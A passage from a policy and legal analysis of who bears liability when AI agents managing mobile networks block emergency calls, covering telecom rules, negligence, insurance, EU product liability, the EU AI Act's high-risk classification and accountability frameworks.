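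The United Kingdom kept the EU's "all necessary measures" wording in Ofcom's General Conditions, the rules that phone companies must follow. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its relevant turnover. It fined BT £17.5 million for the company's 2023 failure, less than 0.1% of BT's annual revenue.

| | Main duty | Early reporting deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Connect the call unless the cause was beyond the company's control | Updates at least every six hours on the first day of a major outage | A$30 million per breach |
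| United States | Transmit every 911 call | 30 minutes to warn call centres; two hours to notify the FCC | About $250,000 per breach, or $2.5 million if it continues |
| EU | Take all necessary measures | 24 hours under NIS2 | National law; for NIS2 breaches, at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | Take all necessary measures | As soon as reasonably practicable | 10% of relevant turnover |

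The difference in wording could matter when an agent fails. In Australia, a lost call is normally a breach, and the operator's precautions mainly affect the size of the penalty. In the United Kingdom and the EU, the operator can argue that it committed no breach because it took every necessary measure. To show this, it would need evidence from trials, permission limits and override drills, much of which operators do not yet have.

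### When a contractor causes the failure

Operators outsourced network work long before AI agents existed, and regulators have not treated a contractor's mistake as an excuse. In December 2015 a flood disabled a BT exchange in York. KCOM, the main phone company in Hull, relied on that exchange to carry its emergency calls, and its customers could not reach 999 for about four hours. Although BT ran the exchange and nobody caused the flood, Ofcom fined KCOM £900,000 in 2017 because its emergency call route had a single point of failure.

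In April 2014 Intrado, which routed 911 calls for several US phone companies, failed to deliver more than 6,600 calls across seven states. A counter in its conventional software had reached a preset limit, so the system stopped assigning calls to lines. In 2015 settlements with the FCC, two phone companies that relied on Intrado, CenturyLink and Verizon, paid $16 million and $3.4 million respectively, while Intrado itself paid $1.4 million.

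Section 217 of the US Communications Act treats the acts and failures of any "agent, or other person acting for" a phone company as the company's own. Congress wrote this rule in 1934 about people and businesses, so "agent" does not automatically include an AI agent, but it could include a supplier that runs one on the company's behalf.

Similarly, in Australia, a note to section 14 of the Determination confirms that a phone company must give callers access to 000 even if another company owns or operates the network. A small reseller therefore has to rely on another company's network to meet this duty, and may not know about the agents running it. The reseller would have a stronger argument than the network's owner that an agent's mistake was beyond its control. In the Optus case, ACMA sued Optus Mobile, although Nokia's engineers had locked the gateway.

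None of these cases involved an AI agent, but an operator's duty presumably stays the same when its contractor replaces engineers with software. Regulators have less power over the agent's supplier than over the operator. Intrado answered to the FCC because it handled 911 calls itself, but a company that sold an operator an agent for retuning cells probably would not answer to it. Australian law also penalises anyone "knowingly concerned" in a breach, but a supplier surprised by its agent's mistake would lack the necessary knowledge.

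### Proving that a lost call caused a death

If ACMA wins its case, Optus Mobile will pay the penalty to the Commonwealth, not to the callers. A family seeking compensation has to bring its own claim, usually for negligence. The family must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a loss for which the law allows damages.

The basic facts of an outage can be disputed. After a person died in South Australia around the time of Telstra's July 2026 outage, the company said there had been no active outage in the area (SBS News, *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died*, 2026). Reports differ on how many deaths to link to the 2025 Optus outage, and linking a death to an outage does not establish that the person would have lived if the call had connected.

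That medical question defeats many claims. Let p₁ be the chance of survival if the call connects and p₀ the chance if it fails. Assume that prompt help never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Among people whose calls failed and who then died, the proportion who would have survived with help is:

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Courts in England and Australia generally require the family to show that survival was more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. The figures in the next table are invented.

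| Emergency | Survival if the call connects | Survival if it fails | Share of deaths due to the lost call | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 30% | 10% | 22% | Claim fails |
| Severe bleeding | 60% | 20% | 50% | Claim narrowly fails |
| Asthma attack | 90% | 50% | 80% | Claim can succeed |

With these figures, lost calls would have caused about 22 of every 100 cardiac arrest deaths, but all 100 families would lose their claims. The rule can also favour families. All 100 asthma claims could succeed, although 20 of those patients would have died anyway. Evidence about the individual patient can move a case above or below the threshold.

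Some courts award damages for a lost chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington State's Supreme Court allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Under that approach, the family in the cardiac arrest example might receive 20% of the full damages, because the lost call reduced the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), as did Australia's High Court in *Tabet v Gett* (2010).

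The defendant may also have owed no duty of care. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable for arriving late after it had accepted a call about an asthma attack. But police usually owe no such duty. In 2009 Joanna Michael called 999 from a mobile phone in Cardiff because a former partner was threatening her. A mast routed the call to a neighbouring police force, which passed on an incomplete account, and the local force gave the call a lower priority. The former partner killed her before officers arrived. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the UK Supreme Court rejected the family's negligence claim but let a human rights claim go to trial.

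It is less clear when a phone operator owes this duty, especially to someone who is not its customer. The caller may have borrowed the phone, and the patient may be someone other than the caller. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that a tenant who fell on dark stairs during a blackout could not sue the electricity company over the fall, because the landlord was the customer for the power on the stairs. The court wanted to limit the company's liability, and a phone operator could argue for the same limit after a nationwide outage.

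If a court finds a duty, the family still has to show that the operator was careless. An agent's mistake does not prove this, because a well-tested agent can fail even when its operator is careful. An audit trail could supply evidence of carelessness. In the invented example of cell 117, where an agent used an old coverage map, the operator would struggle to defend a check that accepted maps of any age.

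### Immunity for 911 services and their suppliers

US states give 911 services extra protection from lawsuits, and many bar claims for ordinary negligence. Federal law gives wireless companies and emergency call centres at least as much protection as state law gives the local phone company. Lawmakers feared that the threat of large damages would make companies reluctant to provide 911 service.

Texas explicitly extends its liability protection to equipment manufacturers and developers of software used in providing 911 service. A claimant there must prove gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct. The law would probably protect the supplier of an AI agent that answers 911 calls. An agent that saves energy across a whole mobile network is less certain to count as software used in providing 911 service, even though that network carries some 911 calls.

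Gross negligence usually requires more than a mistake, such as ignoring a known serious risk. Suppose engineers had rejected three proposals to switch off cell 117, each time because callers would lose coverage, and a manager then removed the approval step to save time. The record of those rejections could support a finding of gross negligence.

### Contract caps and insurance

An operator that pays a penalty or damages will try to recover some of the money from its supplier, but supplier contracts usually cap the amount. OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 limited most liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, though a large operator can negotiate its own terms.

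Suppose an operator pays A$4 million a year for an agent, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If the agent blocks emergency calls and the operator faces a penalty of A$50 million and A$6 million in compensation, the operator could recover at most A$4 million of the A$56 million, or about 7%. It might recover less if the contract excludes regulatory penalties or indirect losses. The supplier then has much less to lose from a dangerous mistake than the operator, although it has more control over the model.

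A liability cap in the contract between the operator and the supplier does not bind an injured caller who never agreed to it. English law also prevents a business from using a contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But the caller must still establish a claim against the supplier, which may have had no dealings with the public.

Insurance may not fill the gap, because insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury under a general liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy, which applies to almost any use of AI. An operator could therefore be insured for an outage caused by an engineer but not for the same outage caused by a language-model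 agent. If a failure had several causes, the insurer and the operator might argue for years about whether the AI was one of them.

Some insurers do cover AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools perform badly. An insurer that knows it is covering an agent can ask for test results and set limits, much as a fire insurer can require sprinklers. But evidence about rare failures is scarce, so a fair premium would still be hard to calculate. Many legal systems also restrict insurance against penalties.

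### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim against suppliers of products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

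A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to learn after the sale. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if the update was within its control. This rule on updates suits AI agents, whose suppliers may replace the model several times a year.

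The directive also reduces what a claimant has to prove. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and must presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. These rules could help a family show that an agent caused a call to fail, but they may be less helpful in showing that an ambulance would have saved the patient.

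In the cell 117 example, the family could argue that a safe agent would not have relied on a 41-day-old map. The supplier might reply that the operator should have updated it. Under the directive, another party's contribution does not reduce what the supplier owes the injured person, so the supplier would have to pay first and pursue the operator afterwards. It is still unclear whether courts will hold a supplier liable when its agent cut off someone's access to help but did not cause the medical emergency.

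Operators may also be liable under the directive. It does not cover a phone service as such, but it treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies another company's product outside the original manufacturer's control can also count as a manufacturer. An operator that retrained a supplier's agent on its own network data might therefore take on the supplier's liability.

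The new directive's start date will leave similar agents under different rules for years. An agent already in use in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. This changes only if a later modification is substantial enough to make the agent a new product. Operators and claimants may dispute whether a new model is a routine update or a new product.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not a shop's lost sales. It also gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit that defence.

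The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output, and it would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family that sues an operator for supervising an agent badly must therefore rely on national negligence law.

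### Who bears the loss

The outcome for a person affected by an outage depends heavily on the kind of loss.

| Loss | Possible source of payment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Death of someone who would probably have lived | Operator, through negligence; in the EU, also the agent's supplier | Duty of care, immunity and medical proof |
| Death of someone with a small chance of survival | Operator, in some US states | England and Australia generally award nothing for the lost chance |
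| Fear or delay without lasting injury | Operator, through goodwill or a complaints scheme | Courts rarely award damages for distress alone |
| A business's lost sales | Operator, under its contract | Caps and exclusions; product liability does not apply |
| The operator's penalty | Mostly the operator | The supplier's cap and limits on insurance |

The Australian Government advises customers who want compensation to ask their provider first and then go to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman. The Ombudsman is a free complaints service that considers what is fair as well as what the law requires, and it can help customers get compensation for financial and non-financial loss. This route is far simpler than a court case, but the customer still has to start it and persuade the provider or the Ombudsman that a payment is due.

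The September 2026 Senate report recommended automatic compensation for people affected by outages. Crosby (2026) writes in *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul* that the Greens, Labor and the Coalition all supported the report, but iTnews' *Aussie mobile telcos face 'automatic' customer compensation for outages* reports that the major parties split on this proposal. A flat payment for lost service would be easy to make after an agent's mistake because nobody would need to establish why the agent acted as it did. It would do little for a family whose relative had a 30% chance of survival and lost most of it when the call failed. Under Australian law, the operator could owe that family nothing for the death, even though it could owe the Commonwealth up to A$30 million for the failed call.

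## What AI laws and risk frameworks require

Under telecommunications law, an operator is responsible for whether an emergency call gets through. AI law governs how companies build, test and supervise the software, so a company can break it even if no call fails. The most detailed AI law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, many of which are defined by the uses listed in Annex III.

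The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). It also added rules on which systems count as safety components, and whether the duties apply to an agent in a mobile network depends on that classification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the new wording.

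### Software that sorts emergency calls

Annex III lists AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples. Software that assigns an urgency level to calls to 112, the EU's emergency number, is high-risk. So is a tool that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call taker, as the cardiac arrest software did in the Copenhagen trial. A tool that only transcribes calls is not covered, even if it picks out keywords.

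The Commission's draft treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a supplier cannot avoid that status by promising that people will make the decisions. It also cannot avoid the status by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent transcribes a call, another extracts the symptoms and a third ranks the caller, the draft treats all three as a single high-risk system.

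The high-risk rules apply less clearly to an AI call taker on an administrative line. If it only takes reports of stolen bicycles, it probably does not classify emergency calls, but it arguably does if it also listens for mentions of chest pain and transfers those callers to a dispatcher. A supplier might then be tempted to leave out the check for emergencies to avoid those rules, even though this would make the agent more dangerous.

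The draft excludes systems that carry emergency call traffic from this part of the list, on the grounds that such a system may affect whether a service is available but is "not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes". An agent that retunes or switches off cells can therefore be high-risk only under another heading, most likely critical infrastructure.

### Is an energy-saving agent a safety component?

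For networks, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the second criterion can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

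The 2026 amendment added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. But paragraph 1b still includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Sharma's energy-saving agent is a good test case. It switches off an idle cell that is the only one in its area carrying the emergency slice.

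This agent is arguably not a safety component, because its purpose is to save electricity. The Commission's draft also requires a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, as a fire alarm system does in a cloud data centre, and switching off a cell does not damage the mast. The draft lists network optimisation and the prediction of network load as uses that are not high-risk. If every program whose failure could interrupt an emergency call were a safety component, most of the AI in a mobile network would be high-risk, and paragraph 1a would exclude very little.

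The main argument for including the agent is that paragraph 1b applies whatever the agent's purpose, and without the cell, someone nearby who needs an ambulance may be unable to call one. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports inclusion. It describes safety components as protecting either the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people, whereas the Commission's draft requires them to protect physical integrity in every case. However, the recital refers to systems used to protect people, and an energy-saving agent isn't used for that.

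Some of the Commission's examples favour classing the energy-saving agent as high-risk. The draft classes an AI traffic control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could block ambulances, and a lost emergency call also delays an ambulance. It excludes a traffic analysis tool partly because the tool does not directly trigger changes, whereas the energy-saving agent does. However, the examples are not always consistent. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes software that detects anomalies in power-grid data to support decisions about critical functions as high-risk, but excludes very similar software that flags anomalies for a person to check.

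A supplier could also argue, though weakly, that the agent did not malfunction, since it correctly found an idle cell and switched it off. An agent that removes an area's emergency coverage has still failed callers, even if it did so because nobody designed it to check for that coverage.

The amended text supports including this agent, but the draft guidelines, which the Commission published in May before the EU adopted the amendment, support leaving it out. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

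Sharma writes that AI managing critical telecoms infrastructure is "likely high-risk under Annex III". That is too broad, because Sharma does not apply the safety component test. An agent that sorts fault tickets or forecasts traffic would almost certainly fall outside Annex III. The claim is much stronger for an agent that can remove the last emergency coverage in an area. An operator could weaken the case for high-risk status and make callers safer by blocking that action with a fixed rule.

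The Commission's draft covers a network only if a member state has formally identified its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. This condition could exclude even the most dangerous agent. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same agent could then be high-risk at one operator but not at its competitor. An operator need not tell its supplier that it has this status, so a caller may be unable to find out whether the duties apply. The condition is open to challenge because the Act borrows only the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on whether a network is necessary for an essential service, not on who runs it.

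The definition may also cover some safety checks. One of Sharma's validators is an AI model meant to stop other agents from doing harm, so it fits the first half of the definition better than the energy-saving agent does. If a court agreed, an operator that added the validator could take on high-risk duties it would otherwise have avoided. A fixed rule written by staff would not bring those duties, because the Act does not treat such simple rules as AI.

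The Act also covers safety components of regulated products, including radio equipment, that need an outside assessment. This probably doesn't extend to agents built into most base stations, because the amendment excludes products that need the assessment solely because of risks such as radio interference, provided those risks do not affect health and safety.

The Commission could settle the matter by adding a use to Annex III. It can do this without a new law if that use is at least as risky as those already listed. It would have to consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and whether the people affected can opt out. Emergency callers cannot choose which agent manages the nearest cell, so an agent that can remove emergency coverage would be a strong candidate for the list.

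### What the provider and the deployer must do

The Act divides the duties for a high-risk agent between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. According to McCann FitzGerald, the dates have changed but the substantive duties have not.

| Duty | Provider, usually the supplier | Deployer, usually the operator or emergency call centre |
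|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the agent before selling it | Follow the instructions; make sure that any input data it controls is relevant |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
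| Monitoring | Collect and review data on the agent's performance throughout its life | Watch the agent; if it may be dangerous, suspend it and warn the provider and the authority |
| Serious incidents | Investigate and report to the national authority | Tell the provider immediately, then the authority |

The invented case of cell 117, in which an agent relied on a 41-day-old coverage map, shows how blame could be split under these duties. If the agent were high-risk, the operator would probably have broken its duty on input data, because it controlled the map and had not updated it. The supplier would have to explain why it designed a coverage check that accepted a map of any age.

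The Act requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. This suits rare failures, but the Act doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. One provider could aim for fewer than one harmful change in 10,000 and another for fewer than one in 100, as long as each judged the remaining risk acceptable. For call sorting and critical infrastructure, providers also assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor. A national authority may not look at a provider's reasoning until after a failure.

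The logging duty is similarly open-ended. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists no required fields for these uses. A log could comply without recording that an engineer approved a change after only nine seconds. The minimum retention period of six months is also short. Coroners were still investigating the 2025 Optus outage a year later, when an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted them. Other laws can require operators to keep logs longer.

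Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output and override or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. Article 14 gives the override power to people, so the automatic blocking of unsafe decisions, which Sharma lists as a way to meet the override requirement, is not human oversight. Sharma's design also refers decisions to staff, which comes closer if the staff have time to look at them. The Act requires the deployer to support its overseers but does not limit how many decisions one person may have to review.

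An emergency call centre run by a public body must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it to sort calls, for example whether the software understands some accents less well than others. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment, so an operator would not need one for a network agent. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) expects that emergency services will have to review some of their practices.

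### How an operator can become the provider

An operator that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is the provider. An operator that buys an agent can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk agent, changing an agent's purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk, or substantially modifying a high-risk agent.

An organisation can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by changing what the system is used for, without retraining the model. Suppose an emergency call centre buys a general chatbot to answer questions about parking permits, then instructs it to rank emergency calls. The new use is high-risk, so the call centre is now the provider. It has to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and assess compliance for a model it may know little about.

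A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A supplier that planned for monthly model updates could therefore make them without repeating the assessment. Replacing the model itself, or removing a rule that protected the last emergency cell, would be much more likely to count as a substantial modification by the operator. Changing a setting that the supplier designed for operators to adjust would probably count as ordinary use.

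When an operator becomes the provider, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system. The supplier must still cooperate and share the technical information the operator needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers therefore have a reason to rule this out in their contracts, and an operator that ignored such a clause could be left with all of the provider's duties and little of the information needed to carry them out. Product liability law has a similar rule on modification but applies its own test, so an operator could count as the manufacturer under that law without being the provider under AI law.

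### Reporting serious incidents

An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure also counts.

The word "irreversible" in the AI Act could exclude most network failures from its reporting requirement. If a high-risk agent cut off a city's emergency calls for 14 hours and engineers then restored them, the disruption would be serious but reversible. The provider might not have to report it unless it led to a death or another listed harm.

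If someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects that the agent caused the death, and no later than 10 days after learning of the death. A family claiming compensation usually has to meet a much harder test than suspicion. The deadline is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

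The provider must also investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule should stop a provider from quietly replacing a faulty model with a corrected one before anyone else can test the faulty one.

Some sectors, including digital infrastructure, already report disruptions under other EU laws. In these sectors, the AI Act requires a further report only if the incident involves fundamental rights, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. This exception applies only to providers that already have an equivalent reporting duty. An operator that built its own agent might qualify, since NIS2 already requires it to report significant incidents. A supplier without an equivalent duty would have to report every serious incident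 involving its high-risk agents.

### Older systems and penalties

The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, but some agents will stay outside them. McCann FitzGerald explains that a system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities' older systems must still comply by 2 August 2030. A public emergency call centre that bought call-sorting software in 2026 would therefore have until that date, while a private operator's network agent could remain exempt indefinitely. As under the product liability rules, giving an agent a new model could lead to a dispute over whether the change is significant.

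National market surveillance authorities enforce the duties. They can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for smaller companies. Each country decides whether to allow fines against public bodies, so a publicly run emergency call centre might face no fine for breaking the rules.

### Voluntary frameworks in the United States

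No US federal law imposes comparable duties on AI in emergency communications. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework recommends that an organisation document who does what, that its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and that someone be assigned to shut down a system that does not perform as intended.

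NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that uses AI, so it does not specify whether the operator, the supplier or the emergency call centre should do each task. Two companies could both follow it and each assume the other was checking the coverage map.

In 2026 NIST started work on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify an agent and limit its authority, and proposed a version of its framework for critical infrastructure. This work could produce advice that fits an agent that controls live network cells, but following it would still be voluntary.

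The Department of Homeland Security's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) comes closer to assigning tasks to named parties. It has separate recommendations for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, government, and civil society. It recommends that developers test their models for bias, failures and vulnerabilities, and that infrastructure operators tell the public how they use AI, monitor how it performs, and share the results with developers. The supplier of an energy-saving agent, for example, would test it before the sale, and the operator would report any cells the agent wrongly switched off.

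The department drew up this framework with an advisory board that included the heads of several leading AI companies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board's creation, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. The framework lost its main sponsor, but companies' legal duties did not change because the framework had never imposed any.

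The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that each emergency call centre write an AI implementation plan, list the data it holds and how staff use it, encrypt that data, and restrict access to people who need it. It also suggests adding a risk assessment to the centre's plan for continuing to work in an emergency, and warns that an outside company may process data from AI tools.

This is sensible security advice, but it doesn't specify who in the centre should carry it out, and it gives the supplier no tasks. It also doesn't cover what a centre should record when software ranks a caller, or who may overrule the ranking. A centre could follow every recommendation and still be unable to explain why a caller with chest pain had waited 20 minutes.

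### International standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in organisations. Senior managers must assign responsibilities, and the organisation must assess its risks and keep records. The standard also lists controls for logging events while a system is in use and for dividing responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the decision in writing.

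Private auditors can certify that a company meets the standard and withdraw the certificate if it stops. An operator could make certification a condition of buying an agent, which would give the supplier a commercial reason to comply. But the certificate covers the company's management practices, not how often the agent fails. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, only gives guidance on managing AI risks.

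The EU is developing its own standards to support the AI Act. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, which is not true of a provider that follows ISO/IEC 42001. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Suppliers therefore have little more than a year to apply the standards, most of which have not been published yet.

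### The frameworks compared

Of these frameworks, only the AI Act gives named parties duties that an authority can enforce.

| Framework | Who is answerable | What must be recorded | Who can stop the agent | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider for design and testing; the deployer for use | Events throughout the system's life, with logs kept for at least six months | People the deployer assigns, using controls the provider builds | National authorities, with fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
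| NIST framework | Executives of each organisation that adopts it | Roles, risks and test results, in whatever form the organisation chooses | Whoever the organisation assigns | Nobody |
| Homeland Security framework | Developers, infrastructure operators and others, each for their own list of tasks | No fixed record; operators share performance results with developers | Left to the infrastructure operator | Nobody |
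| CISA guidance | The emergency call centre | An AI plan and a data inventory; nothing about individual decisions | Not addressed | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Senior managers and the people they assign | Responsibilities, risk assessments and, unless justifiably excluded, event logs | Whoever the organisation assigns | Private auditors, who can withdraw a certificate |

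## Proposals for dividing responsibility among operator, supplier and staff

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, but an emergency call can fail even when both have met them. Someone then has to explain the failure, and someone may have to pay for it. One proposal would make the operator responsible for everything its agents do. Others would assign responsibility to whoever had control or to a senior manager named in advance. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

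An invented case helps compare these views. At 2 am an energy-saving agent switches off the only cell providing emergency coverage in its area, as in Sharma's guard-rail example, but this time no check stops it. Someone nearby has chest pain, dials the emergency number and cannot get through.

### The operator answers for everything

The operator holds the licence, chose the agent, decided which cells it could switch off, and keeps the savings on electricity. Callers also know who their operator is, but few have heard of the agent's supplier. If the operator is always accountable, a family can complain without first finding out how the agent works.

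A Canadian tribunal used similar reasoning in 2024, in a case described in *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026). Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case had one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal able to hear it, and that AI failures rarely meet all these conditions.

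The main objection to holding the operator responsible is that it may be unable to prevent a failure that its supplier could have prevented easily. A penalty gives the operator a reason to press the supplier, but a small operator has little bargaining power, and supplier contracts usually cap how much it can recover. A company can also accept responsibility without naming anyone at fault, as Optus did after its 2025 outage. *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) makes a similar complaint about banking, where penalties against large companies came to look like a cost of doing business.

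### Responsibility follows control

On this view, whoever could have prevented the failure should answer for it. This seems fairer, and it gives the company that can fix the problem a reason to do so. People already think about ordinary products this way. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual describes what a product will do, which gives the user control over it and therefore responsibility for the results.

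Medsker and Virmani divide the duties for AI agents similarly. Developers should build agents that need few permissions and be honest about what the agents cannot do. The companies that deploy them should limit the agents' access to live systems and ensure that staff can refuse an action in practice. If a model defect that only the supplier could have found switched off the emergency cell, the supplier would be accountable.

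In practice it can be hard to establish who had control, and an emergency caller's family may have to wait while the companies dispute it. TM Forum warns that responsibility could become "fragmented across agents, models, platforms and suppliers". TeckNexus, in *AI Agents Solved Telecom's Automation Problem*, says most of the industry cannot yet say who signs off on a decision that three agents reached across two suppliers' systems.

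The rule could also reward companies for avoiding control. A supplier could sell an agent with 200 adjustable settings and a manual that makes the operator responsible for all of them. An operator could skip testing its supplier's updates and then plead ignorance. To prevent this, the rule would have to hold companies responsible for what they should have controlled as well as what they did control, so someone would need to decide in advance who does tasks such as testing.

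### A named senior manager answers

The third proposal comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, quotes this line in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

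Since 2016, every senior manager at a UK bank has needed a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank has had to keep a map of how it is managed. Hickman counts 21 responsibilities that the rules prescribe, each of which should go to one person. The regulator can penalise a manager for a failure in their area only if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

One case under the regime closely resembles a network failure caused by a supplier, though it did not involve an AI agent. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a company in the same group. Online, telephone and branch banking failed, and some problems lasted for months. SABIS had told TSB in a letter that it was confident the platform was ready. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the letter and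 the assurances behind it from SABIS's own suppliers were partly statements of "good intention or expectation". TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, relied on them without checking whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically. The regulator fined Abarca £81,620. TSB paid £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. A network manager who accepted a supplier's word that an updated agent was safe could be in much the same position as Abarca.

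The evidence that the regime changed conduct is encouraging but weak. About 95% of the firms in the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of those covered. A sample of 120 can be large enough if it is balanced, so the bigger problem is that the firms were reporting on their own behaviour to their regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how banks treat customers, interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms but acknowledges in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* that it did not check their answers against documents. Jones reports that a survey of 60 senior managers by the trade body UK Finance found that banks had become more cautious about risk, but found less evidence of change among more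 junior staff.

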